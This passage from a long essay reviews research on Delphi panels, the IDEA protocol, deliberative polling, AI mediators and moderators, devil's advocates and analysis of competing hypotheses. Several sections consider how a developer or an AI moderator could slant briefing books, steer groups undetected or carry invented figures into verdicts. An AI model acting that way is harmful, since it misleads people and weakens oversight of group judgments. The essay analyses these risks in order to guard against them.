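Bolger and colleagues' 2023 experiment casts some doubt on whether reasons are enough. They asked 252 people ten yes-or-no questions about coming events. After answering, each participant saw 6 to 18 other answers with reasons and could revise their own. The experimenters had collected these answers beforehand and always chose them so that two-thirds contradicted the participant. In half of the conditions, each side's answers all came with versions of a single reason, and in the other half they had three different reasons among them.

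Three different reasons generally persuaded people no more often than one reason reworded, though the effect varied somewhat with the number of answers shown. If people were weighing the reasons, three should have persuaded them more often. Participants' initial confidence also made no difference to whether they switched answers, which weakens the hope that knowledgeable panelists will feel confident and hold firm. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking switched more often. Panel size had no effect on how much accuracy improved.

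The design can't show how often real panels improve, because everyone who started with the right answer faced a majority for the wrong one. But if a persuader had misled most of a panel, its few correct members would be in that same position. It therefore seems wise to keep the first-round answers and the minority's reasons, and to show both to whoever relies on the verdict.

### The IDEA protocol

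The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a variant of Delphi that restores open discussion, but holds it between two rounds of private estimates. Participants first study the question alone and write down their lowest and highest plausible values and a best estimate. They then see everyone's estimates without names and discuss them with a facilitator, who clears up misunderstandings and gets them to test each other's evidence. They don't have to agree. Each participant then gives a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages the second estimates.

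In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), Hemming, Walshe and colleagues tested the protocol by email on forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef. Seventy-six people in eight groups gave first estimates, and 58 of them completed the second round. Of the 44 who changed at least one best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. The groups gained less. Six became slightly more accurate and two slightly less, and when a typical group's combined estimate changed, it got closer to the truth only about half the time. However, the groups' ranges became more trustworthy. They were supposed to contain the true value 80% of the time, and the typical rate rose from 69% to 77%.

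Some of the largest corrections came from participants noticing mistakes, with little weighing of evidence. One participant had predicted that divers would count 60 crown-of-thorns starfish in each two-minute survey of a reef, realised the mistake during the discussion, and changed the estimate to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. There was little sign of conformity, since participants changed a median of only three of their thirteen best estimates. The study had no control group that answered twice without discussion, but Navajas and colleagues tested this at their public event and found that a second attempt hardly helped.

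The reef study also found that neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted who would be accurate. If the panel had not been anonymous and panelists had deferred to its senior members, they would have gained nothing by it.

A second test used questions closer to judging somebody else's argument. Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, asked 25 people in five groups to estimate the probability that each of 25 published findings from social and behavioural science would hold up when other researchers repeated the study. After a face-to-face discussion, 254 of their judgments had improved, 121 had got worse and 250 were unchanged. Their Brier scores, which measure the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the finding held up, 0 if it didn't), fell by 0.03 on average. The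 participants had started with scores between 0.127 and 0.251, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Their averaged probabilities were on the correct side of 50% for 84% of the findings.

Later results were weaker. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) used a structured protocol of this kind. Experienced participants classified 61% of the claims correctly and beginners 69%, a difference that was not significant. The beginners revised their answers more after talking to their peers.

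In a much larger American research programme, the team that used IDEA was right about 76% of the time by its best measure, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). A separate team that used prediction markets was right 78% of the time. Traders in such a market usually see little more than prices, so a careful exchange of reasons may not be necessary for a good forecast. But such an exchange leaves a written explanation, which an overseer may need when defending a verdict.

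### Language models as panelists

Two recent studies used language models instead of people. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested whether sharing answers makes models more accurate. Groups of three models forecast 202 events, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. The researchers scored each group's median forecast with log loss, a penalty that grows steeply as the probability given to the actual outcome falls.

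When the three models came from different companies and had the same information, the exchange cut the penalty from 0.501 to 0.481, or about 4%. When each of the three had different information, the improvement was similar but not statistically significant. Three copies of one model gained nothing and may have got slightly worse, presumably because copies share their errors. The 4% gain had a p-value of 0.017, which would not have been significant if the researchers had applied a standard correction for the four such tests they ran. That correction requires a value below 0.0125.

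Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, automated the whole procedure, with five copies of a model playing different experts and another model as mediator. (This is not the Lorenz of the Zurich experiment.) Their panels predicted how well AI agents would do on computer security tests, and for the two strongest models the predictions correlated with the real results at between 0.91 and 0.98. However, the panelists answered only once for these predictions, without seeing each other's answers, so the result shows that models can make good estimates but not whether Delphi improves them.

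Lorenz and Fritz ran two rounds when they compared the models with human experts on questions that have no known answer. In one comparison, the feedback between rounds reduced the average difference between "experts" played by the same model from 2.4 percentage points to 0.5. The difference between two models playing the same expert fell only from 4.8 points to 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of first-round answers and by the disagreement between models.

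### The facilitator's power

Delphi panelists can't object to the framing of a question as easily as people in an open discussion can, because they hear from each other only through the facilitator. *The Delphi method*, a chapter in OTexts' forecasting textbook, says that a good facilitator can dramatically improve the chances of success. A bad facilitator can presumably do comparable damage.

The wording of a question can shift a whole panel. In one of Lorenz and Fritz's comparisons, the briefing said that 30% of ransomware victims pay and that those who pay hand over $550,000. The question was meant to be about the size of a payment when a victim pays, but four of the five panelists on each model's panel multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. When the researchers reworded the question, one model's estimates came within 6% of the human experts' median. Nobody had tried to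 mislead the panelists, and discussion was unlikely to reveal the mistake because most of them had made it.

The facilitator also decides what the panelists learn about each other. Bolger and colleagues' participants took part in what looked to them like an ordinary two-round Delphi, but the experimenters had arranged for each of them to be in the minority. A dishonest facilitator could do the same, and someone who won over the facilitator wouldn't need to persuade each panelist.

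Delphi's defenders can point out that a chair also steers an open meeting, often without leaving a record. A Delphi study records the questions, answers, summaries and revisions, so someone else can check the summaries against the answers. Lorenz and Fritz found the ransomware mistake by reading the panelists' reasoning. A Delphi study can also leave the facilitator less to decide. In the reef study, every participant received the comments and a graph of all the group's estimates, so nobody had to trust a summary. The facilitator still reworded two ambiguous questions between rounds and asked the people with the highest and lowest estimates to explain them.

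Wintle and colleagues also used facilitators who didn't know which findings had held up, so they couldn't nudge a group towards the right answer. The facilitators all worked from the same checklist. They might still have favoured an answer and steered the group towards it.

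## Does deliberative polling change minds by reasons or by social pressure?

A Delphi facilitator alone controls what panelists learn about each other. Deliberative polling divides that power among a committee, several moderators and rival experts, and lets the participants talk face to face. The political scientist James Fishkin designed it to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe a version that fills a long weekend:

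1. Organisers draw a random sample of the public. This stops campaigners from filling the room with supporters and brings together people who would rarely talk to each other.
2. Participants answer a questionnaire before they see any of the material, which gives a baseline.
3. They receive a briefing book with the best arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee whose members disagree with each other checks it for accuracy and balance, to guard against one-sided persuasion.
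4. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups, to which the organisers assign them at random. Moderators raise arguments from both sides, keep their own views to themselves and never call for a show of hands, so nobody can see a majority forming.
5. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts with opposing views.
6. Participants answer the first questionnaire again, confidentially. The group doesn't have to reach a decision, so nobody has to go along with one.
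7. Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without attending, to show how much opinion would have changed anyway.

When organisers gave some people only the information, those people changed their opinions little or not at all. Fishkin and colleagues think this is because people need discussion to weigh arguments properly. A sceptic could reply that the people who only read the material were also free of social pressure.

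### Group polarization

When people discuss an issue with others who agree with them, their average opinion tends to move further in the direction it already leaned. This is called group polarization. Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie demonstrated it with 63 citizens of Colorado in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2006). People from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, met in separate groups without a moderator to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three issues and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, so the two cities ended up further apart. Opinions within each group also became more alike.

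Social pressure may explain some of this, since people compare themselves with the rest of the group and adjust. But they also hear an unbalanced set of arguments. Suppose five people each know three arguments for a climate treaty and one against, and no two know the same ones. When they talk, each hears twelve new arguments for the treaty and four against. Someone who ignored the others' opinions and weighed only their arguments would probably still come to favour the treaty more strongly. A group can therefore become more extreme without anybody conforming, and whoever supplies the arguments can decide which way it moves.

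Deliberative polls put people with different views in the same group, which seems to prevent most of the drift towards extremes and conformity. In 21 polls, most of them in the United States and Britain, 372 small groups discussed various issues, giving 2,601 cases of one group discussing one issue. The group's average opinion moved towards the nearer extreme in only 45% of cases. Opinions within the group became more alike in about 60%, but usually by very little. Groups moved towards the initial views of their more advantaged members (men, the better educated or the better paid) in fewer than half of cases. Participants still changed their opinions, by an average of about a fifth of the scale.

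If participants had mostly been giving in to each other, the groups should have converged more than they did and followed their high-status members more often. These results are therefore fairly good evidence against the kind of influence the retired pilot had, but they are much less informative about outside persuasion. A slanted briefing book could push every group in the same direction. If half the groups had started on each side of the issue, half would then appear to polarize and half to become more moderate, and the averages would look normal.

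It is also hard to tell which safeguard explains the different results, because the Colorado groups differed from the deliberative polling groups in several ways, including who was in them and whether they had a moderator.

### America in One Room

Fishkin and colleagues ran a deliberative poll called America in One Room in Dallas in September 2019. The 523 registered voters who completed it met in groups of about 13, and a control group of 844 answered essentially the same questions. Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). On 26 of these, most Democrats and most Republicans had started on opposite sides, with at least 15% of each party at opposite ends of the scale. Some of the shifts on these proposals were very large:

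| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resettle fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Fund a savings bond for every newborn child | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

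The control group's opinions hardly changed. Among participants, the parties' average ratings moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. People who started at 0 or 10 became more moderate on all 26, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone at the end of a scale can only move toward the middle. However, the gap between the two extremes also narrowed significantly compared with the control group.

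Democratic opposition to resettling fewer refugees rose from 58% to 75% while Republicans moved towards the Democrats' position, so the parties didn't simply meet in the middle. Many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances, and their experiences came up in the discussions. Hearing about them may have given other people good reasons to change their minds, or a moving story may have counted for more than it should. The control group missed the whole weekend, so comparing the two groups shows that the weekend changed opinions but not which part of it did so. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group, though people don't always notice when someone is steering them.

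Most of the change in policy opinions didn't last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined the answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Participants' average on immigration fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but rose back to 4.01 ten months later. Compared with the control group, the long-term effects on policy opinions "appear to wash out".

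A year later, Joe Biden led Donald Trump in voting intentions by 28 percentage points among participants and by 4 in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend made people more politically engaged, since participants later followed the campaign more closely and were more likely to think their own opinions worth hearing. Participants were somewhat more liberal and better educated than the control group from the start, which may explain part of the gap. However, a statistical model that allowed for such differences still underestimated support for Biden among participants with moderate policy views.

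The return to earlier opinions fits both explanations of the original change, because people forget arguments and also stop conforming once the group has gone home. Fishkin and colleagues argue that fading doesn't matter for a public consultation, which is supposed to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. It would matter more to a developer who trained an AI system on the participants' verdicts, because the system might keep following opinions that the participants no longer held.

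### What counts as an improvement

Researchers can check whether discussion brings people closer to the truth about the height of the Eiffel Tower, but not about the right minimum wage. The usual argument for more deliberation cites evidence that it changes opinions. *Change for the Better* points out that this argument tacitly assumes people change their minds by weighing reasons. If the changes come from power or conformity, deliberation could make social inequality worse.

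Advocates reply that there is a standard, even if nobody can observe it: the opinion a person would hold with unlimited information and time to think. On a scale from 0 to 1, if A is someone's actual opinion and A* is this ideal one, the quality of the actual opinion is

1 − |A − A*|

Since A* is unknown, researchers look for indirect signs that people are getting closer to it. They test whether participants have learned relevant facts, compare them with a control group, and check whether groups have polarized or deferred to their advantaged members. All of these signs could look good even if participants had learned only facts that favoured one side.

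*DeliberationBench* (2026) uses the opinion changes in earlier deliberative polls as a benchmark for AI persuasion. Participants send two to ten messages about a proposal from one of the polls to a randomly assigned language model, and the researchers compare the participants' change of opinion with the change in the poll. Six of the twelve topics concern how people interact with chatbots. Just using a chatbot might teach people something relevant to those topics, so the experiment needs a control condition.

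It would be somewhat reassuring if a model shifted people's opinions in the same direction as a balanced weekend of discussion, though it could do that with flattery or invented figures. The poll's result would also be a slanted benchmark if its briefing book had been slanted.

### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind replaced both the moderator and the conversation with language models. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, call their system the Habermas Machine, after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. It works like a mediator who meets each party in private:

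1. Each member of a small group, usually of five, writes a short opinion without seeing anyone else's.
2. One model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system holds a simulated election to choose which ones to show the group.
3. The members rank these statements and privately write criticisms of the winner.
4. The system uses the criticisms to draft revised statements. The members rank those too, and finally choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

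The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In one experiment with 75 groups, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were promised a bonus if the group preferred their statement, but they were ordinary participants with some training, so professionals might have done better. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length.

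Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side of an issue, so a group that splits 80 to 20 scores 60. After using the machine, groups scored about eight points higher on average. The score didn't change in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions.

The participants never met, so no one could pressure them in person. But they read a statement meant to express their group's view, and they may have moved towards it because of its arguments or because they thought everyone else believed it. The researchers found that people who saw a larger share of statements on the majority's side didn't move further towards the majority, which is some evidence against simple conformity. Even so, the majority grew in 29–32% of discussions and the minority in only 20–26%.

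The machine's first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 29% on average, equal to the minority's average share of the group. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 36%, which *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes as a tendency to over-weight minority viewpoints. That could be a fault in a political compromise, but on a factual question the minority may include the only person who has noticed an invented figure.

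The researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Agreement rose again, but the assembly left out the expert testimony and fact-finding that such events normally include. The Habermas Machine can't check facts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. They trained it to write statements that people would endorse. If a persuader had convinced all five members of a group that a false figure was true, the machine would probably include it in a clear statement that they all approved.

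Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, summarises some critics' argument that optimising for agreement can produce a shallow consensus that ignores conflicts between values.

### AI moderators

AI can also moderate discussions between people. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 281 groups did a hidden-profile task in which they had to choose the best city for a sporting event. Groups with an AI facilitator shared more information because their least engaged members participated more.

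Sharing more didn't lead to better decisions in Klocke's experiment, but *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Groups chose the right candidate in 26 of 46 cases with an AI facilitator and in 15 of 46 without one. A second version of the facilitator did exactly as well. The size of the benefit is uncertain, since the confidence interval puts the odds of a correct decision with a facilitator at 1.15 to 6.28 times the odds without one.

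AI facilitators can also steer a group. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), 879 people in groups of three decided how to divide real donations between charities. AI facilitation measurably steered the groups' decisions, but it didn't significantly improve agreement or make participation more equal. Participants still preferred to have it, so their satisfaction wasn't evidence that the facilitator was neutral. This makes the favourable ratings of the moderators in Dallas less reassuring.

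Some steering of a discussion may be useful. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested a bot that joined ten-minute discussions about using AI in healthcare and raised arguments nobody had mentioned. The bot widened the range of arguments even when participants knew it was an AI. But whoever runs such a bot can choose which missing arguments it raises.

### Where a persuader could get in

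AI is now a topic of these events as well as a tool for running them. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) cites Stanford deliberations on AI policy, AI agents and AI wearables. Suppose a developer pays for a deliberative poll on whether its AI agents should be allowed to spend users' money without asking each time. The developer wants the participants to say yes, and it uses one of its own models to help prepare the event. It can't choose the participants or see how any of them votes, but it could still influence the result in several ways.

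The briefing book is the most valuable part to influence, because every participant reads it. It could report how many hours the agents save and leave out how often they pay the wrong person. All the participants would then share the same error. The advisory committee could catch a false claim or a missing argument that one of its members knew about. But if only the developer had the data on mistaken payments, even a hostile committee might not realise that anything was missing.

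The developer could also influence the choice of experts. A panel with one supporter and one critic looks balanced even if the critic is a poor speaker who has never studied payment systems. Participants choose the questions, but they have to know what to ask. In Dallas, groups could also send questions to neutral fact-checkers during the event, which would help with claims that public evidence can settle.

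A biased human moderator affects one group of about 13 people, and the organisers may notice that this group's opinions moved differently from the others'. If the same AI model moderates every group, its bias may move them all in the same direction, and the organisers won't be able to detect it by comparing the groups.

A summary of the deliberation can also be a source of undue influence if people act on it. An ordinary deliberative poll is fairly well protected because its main result is a count of confidential answers. A system like the Habermas Machine is more exposed because it produces a text that somebody has to trust. Zaghouani proposes linking each clause of such a text to the contributions behind it, then removing a contribution and generating the text again to see whether the clause depends on it. Participants could also challenge clauses that misrepresent them. This design still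 needs an experimental test. It might expose a claim that no participant had made, but a false claim from the briefing book could pass the check if enough participants had repeated it.

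## Does appointing a devil's advocate help?

A false claim in a briefing book can survive a weekend of discussion if nobody has a reason to attack it. A devil's advocate is assigned to attack it. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts the role's history in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). The Catholic Church introduced the role in 1587 to collect the case against each candidate for sainthood, and dropped it in 1983. When the Church considered Mother Teresa, it heard from the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had already called her a fraud.

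A devil's advocate need not believe the case they argue, though Hitchens did. An appointed advocate attacks the favoured answer because the rules require it. In dialectical inquiry, the appointed critic must also argue for a complete rival plan. Authentic dissent comes from a member who really disagrees. If the panel leaned towards "exploratory research", a devil's advocate would look for flaws in that answer, while a critic using dialectical inquiry would argue that a market already existed. An authentic dissenter might disagree because they remembered buying a ticket.

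### Advocates compared with no advocate

The usual evidence for appointing a devil's advocate is a 1990 meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), it showed that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who didn't. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, add that both techniques had done better than relying on experts without organised conflict.

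A group that talks until it agrees is a fairer comparison for devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry than an unchallenged expert. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) made this comparison with groups of fast-rising middle managers in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*. In a similar experiment from 1986, Schweiger and other colleagues scored groups on the quality of their recommendations and of the assumptions behind them. Groups using either technique scored higher than consensus groups on both measures, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. Members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and keener to keep working together.

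In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro studied 25 groups and got the opposite ranking for assumptions, with devil's advocacy doing better than dialectical inquiry. But the groups that used devil's advocacy took longer to produce a plan. It isn't clear that either technique is better.

It also isn't clear that the benefit comes from disagreement itself. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, accept that these techniques improve group decisions but point out that they also structure the discussion. Research on groupthink suggests that an orderly procedure may help by itself.

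### The same words from someone who means them

Nemeth's experiments separate what a critic says from why the critic says it. In a study she began in 1998, four people sat at a table divided by partitions and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to choose an award for pain and suffering from eight bands in steps of $75,000, and everyone initially favored an award below $150,000.

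The messages that participants thought came from each other were all scripted. Each participant learned that two of the others agreed with her. The third either agreed too or argued for a high award. The arguments for a high award were always the same, but participants in some groups believed they were the person's real opinion, while those in other groups believed the experimenter had asked for them.

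Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced an authentic dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of the case or of other people, and they considered both sides. Those who had faced an appointed advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original position. Nemeth concludes that they seemed to be convincing themselves they had been right.

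Perhaps listeners discount a critic who may not believe the argument. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested this with groups that discussed a management problem for eight rounds. An accomplice typed the same prewritten comments in every group. In some groups she was an appointed devil's advocate. Depending on the group, participants knew she agreed with her assigned position, knew she disagreed with it, or didn't know what she thought. In the remaining groups she was an ordinary member who disagreed.

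The participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. Authentic dissent led to more solutions and more creative ones. An advocate whom everybody knew to be sincere did no better than one known to be pretending, so the appointment itself seems to make dissent less effective. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that you can't argue with someone who is pretending, because nothing you say could change that person's mind.

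These experiments measured thoughts and ideas, and the researchers could not mark answers to either problem as right or wrong. Nemeth argues that dissent improves thinking even when the dissenter is mistaken. That may be true, but more balanced thinking could also lead a judge who was initially right away from the truth.

### Real disagreement before the discussion

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The right answer was Candidate C, who had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. For most groups, the task was a hidden profile. Each member saw three good and three bad points about C, but four good and only two bad about each rival.

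Members named their favourite candidate before they met, and the researchers used those choices to form the groups. The disagreements were therefore real.

| Members' situation before the discussion | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Preferences differed, but nobody preferred C | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Preferences differed, and one member preferred C | 26 of 42 (62%) |
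| Everyone had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when every member was wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. As a result, more of the facts in C's favour came up, even in groups where nobody argued for C. In one group that agreed from the start, the members compared favourites and chose their candidate without mentioning any facts. It made no difference to the decision whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with each other.

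The researchers couldn't randomly assign who preferred C. People who picked C from such slanted information may have been better judges, which could explain part of the 62%. But that can't explain why groups without such a person also improved.

Stasser and Titus found no such benefit in 1985. In their experiment, 12% of groups with conflicting information found the right answer, compared with 24% of groups without it. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reply that Stasser and Titus tried to create disagreement by giving group members different facts, and that these produced the planned preferences in at most 15 of 57 groups.

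In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied how real disagreement and an appointed devil's advocate affect escalation of commitment, the tendency to stick with a losing course of action or invest even more in it. Groups of three made a series of decisions about how to divide money between two options. Members had privately preferred the same option in some groups but not in others, and some groups of each kind had to appoint a devil's advocate. Escalation fell in the groups that had both real disagreement and an advocate.

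This suggests that a devil's advocate can help a group use disagreement it already has, but can't easily substitute for real disagreement when there is none. However, escalating less isn't always wiser, since a losing investment sometimes recovers.

### Why an advocate can work anyway

Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, got a more favourable result. They asked groups to solve a murder mystery by combining clues that different members held. Groups with an appointed devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the case freely, but they also had more personal conflict, which the researchers thought might make a decision harder to carry out.

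Roberto (2012) explains in *Devil's Advocates* that the advocates had instructions to question assumptions, probe lines of thinking and encourage people to think differently. The researchers didn't observe the advocates at work, so it's hard to know which of these mattered. They also warn that the benefit may be smaller when the hidden profile is stronger.

The conflict with Nemeth's results is smaller than it looks, because Nemeth compared an appointed advocate with an authentic dissenter, whereas Waddell and colleagues compared an appointed advocate with free discussion. An appointed advocate could easily be worse than an authentic dissenter and still better than none.

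The outcomes also differed. If an advocate in a murder mystery asks whether anybody knows where the gardener was that night, the question is useful whatever the advocate believes, because another member may have the clue. In a compensation case, no clue is missing, so the listener has to reconsider an opinion, and she may do that more seriously if she thinks the critic is sincere. If so, appointed advocates should be better at bringing out facts than at changing attitudes or prompting original ideas. This remains a conjecture, because none of these experiments varied both the task and the critic's sincerity.

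If the problem is that people know the devil's advocate was appointed, an organiser could try keeping the appointment secret. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) put undisclosed AI teammates, some supportive and some contrarian, into three-member groups, with 905 human participants in all. Participants recognised an AI teammate as an AI only 30.8% of the time.

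Groups of two people and one contrarian AI had worse discussions than all-human groups, and their members felt less safe speaking up. But in a task about ranking equipment for winter survival, people in these groups improved their own answers by about 0.9 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups did. The disagreement may not have caused this, because people who worked with two supportive AIs also improved more than people in all-human groups, and a language model could probably provide some relevant information about winter survival.

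Secret advocates would be a poor choice for a permanent panel because once its members learned of the practice, they could dismiss any real dissenter as another plant.

### Language models in the role

A language model can openly play devil's advocate, so no group member has to risk being disliked. Chiang, Lu and colleagues tried this in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), in which 350 people in 120 groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. A separate AI model advised the groups. It was right 66% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier offences. The researchers had deliberately left these defendants out of its training data.

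The advocate, which ran on GPT-3.5, challenged either the AI's advice or the group's majority. It either posted three criticisms at the start or took part throughout the discussion. Only the version that challenged the AI's advice throughout made groups significantly more accurate, by about 0.14 standard deviations (p = 0.047). With four versions tested, one result so close to the significance threshold could be due to chance. An overseer would most want an advocate to reduce groups' reliance on wrong advice, but none of the versions did so significantly.

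The groups with the most accurate decisions felt the least successful and gave their teammates' information low ratings, so choosing a design by participant satisfaction would have led to a worse one. Some participants also lost patience with advocates that repeated themselves.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports a Korean experiment in which 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" had to make a business decision. Their role instructions led the junior to favour a bolder option. When an AI regularly posted counterarguments, the juniors' satisfaction with the outcome rose by 1.17 points on a seven-point scale. But across the experiment, the decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time.

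A second version let the junior send objections privately to the AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own. This was supposed to protect the junior, but juniors rated how safe they felt to disagree at 3.17 on average, compared with 4.25 when there was no AI. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The system made authentic dissent look artificial, which would make it less effective if Nemeth is right.

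Interviews in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) also show a difference between how an advocate makes people feel and what it changes. One junior participant felt less alone because of the AI advocate, while another doubted that it was worth the effort if the outcome stayed the same.

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, a GPT-5 facilitator helped groups choose the right job candidate. It was partly a devil's advocate, arguing for an alternative when members agreed too quickly, but it also summarised the discussion and prompted quiet members, and the researchers didn't test these functions separately. It didn't know the candidates' ratings, so it couldn't have given the answer away. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so these groups probably had some real disagreement, as did the groups in which Greitemeyer and colleagues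 saw a benefit. But in Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, neither a human nor an AI facilitator significantly changed the groups' decisions.

An advocate who always objects will also object to right answers. *Conversing with a disagreeing LLM improves people's inaccurate predictions* describes two experiments in which 807 adults, working alone, made 4,564 predictions and discussed each with a language model. A critical model led to more accurate final predictions than a supportive one when the first prediction was wrong, but talking to a model made already accurate predictions worse.

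### Debate between appointed advocates

In AI debate, both sides are appointed advocates, and a judge who understands the method knows this. Nemeth's results give some reason to worry that a judge who already favours one answer may see the opposing system as just playing a role and spend the debate thinking of arguments for her own view.

But debate is closer to dialectical inquiry than to devil's advocacy, because each side has to defend a complete answer. Debates also often concern facts that somebody can check. A system doesn't have to believe the position it defends to ask where the budget figure for the supersonic research programme came from, and the question could expose the figure as invented. Sincerity would probably matter more if both sides accepted the same facts and disagreed about whether a policy was fair.

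When one answer is right and the other wrong, every debate includes an advocate for the wrong one. Suppose 70 out of 100 judges would be right without a debate. If the debate leads seven of them to switch to the wrong answer, at least eight of the other 30 must switch to the right one for it to improve the result. Debate is therefore most useful on questions that judges often get wrong alone, and it can do harm on questions they usually get right.

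A debate also does not guarantee that the judges will disagree with each other. A developer could collect private first verdicts from a larger pool of people and choose a panel whose members had answered differently. Those judges would start the debate with a reason to question each other, but none of these experiments tested that arrangement with AI debaters.

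## Does the analysis of competing hypotheses reduce bias?

Judges who disagree have a reason to examine both answers, but they still need a way to compare the evidence. The analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is a written procedure for this, which a judge can use alone or with a panel. Richards Heuer of the Central Intelligence Agency devised it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports an answer one already believes. Heuer (1999) explains in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that analysts usually pick the answer they suspect is right and stop looking once the evidence seems to fit. They often fail to notice that the same evidence also fits other answers.

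The procedure has eight steps:

1. List all the plausible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who have different perspectives. Keep any hypothesis that merely lacks evidence, and drop only those that the evidence contradicts.
2. List the evidence, including assumptions and anything that should have happened but didn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.
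4. Reword the hypotheses if necessary, and delete evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
5. Compare the hypotheses by trying to disprove them. The one with the fewest inconsistent items is probably the most likely.
6. Ask how the conclusion would change if a few crucial items were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely each hypothesis is, including the ones that lost.
8. Name future events that would suggest the conclusion was wrong.

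Heuer thinks the third step may be the most important. In this step, the analyst looks for evidence with high diagnosticity, meaning evidence that helps distinguish between the hypotheses. A high temperature shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness, so it has low diagnosticity for a doctor choosing between two infections.

The panel with the question about supersonic aircraft might fill in the matrix below. In later versions of the method, an item scores −1 if it is inconsistent with a hypothesis, −2 if it is very inconsistent, and 0 otherwise.

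| Evidence | "Exploratory research" | "Existing market" |
|---|---|---|
| Congress debated supersonic aircraft | 0 | 0 |
| The AI system cites a research budget | 0 | 0 |
| An airline timetable lists supersonic flights | −2 | 0 |
| The retired pilot says nobody ever sold a ticket | 0 | −1 |
| Total | −2 | −1 |

The debates in Congress fit both answers, so the panel can delete that row. The invented budget figure doesn't affect the result, because a government can pay for research and restrict a market at the same time. "Existing market" comes out ahead only because of the timetable. If the timetable turned out to advertise flights that never took place, "exploratory research" would win, so the judges should check it before arguing about anything else.

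### Where the scores depart from probability theory

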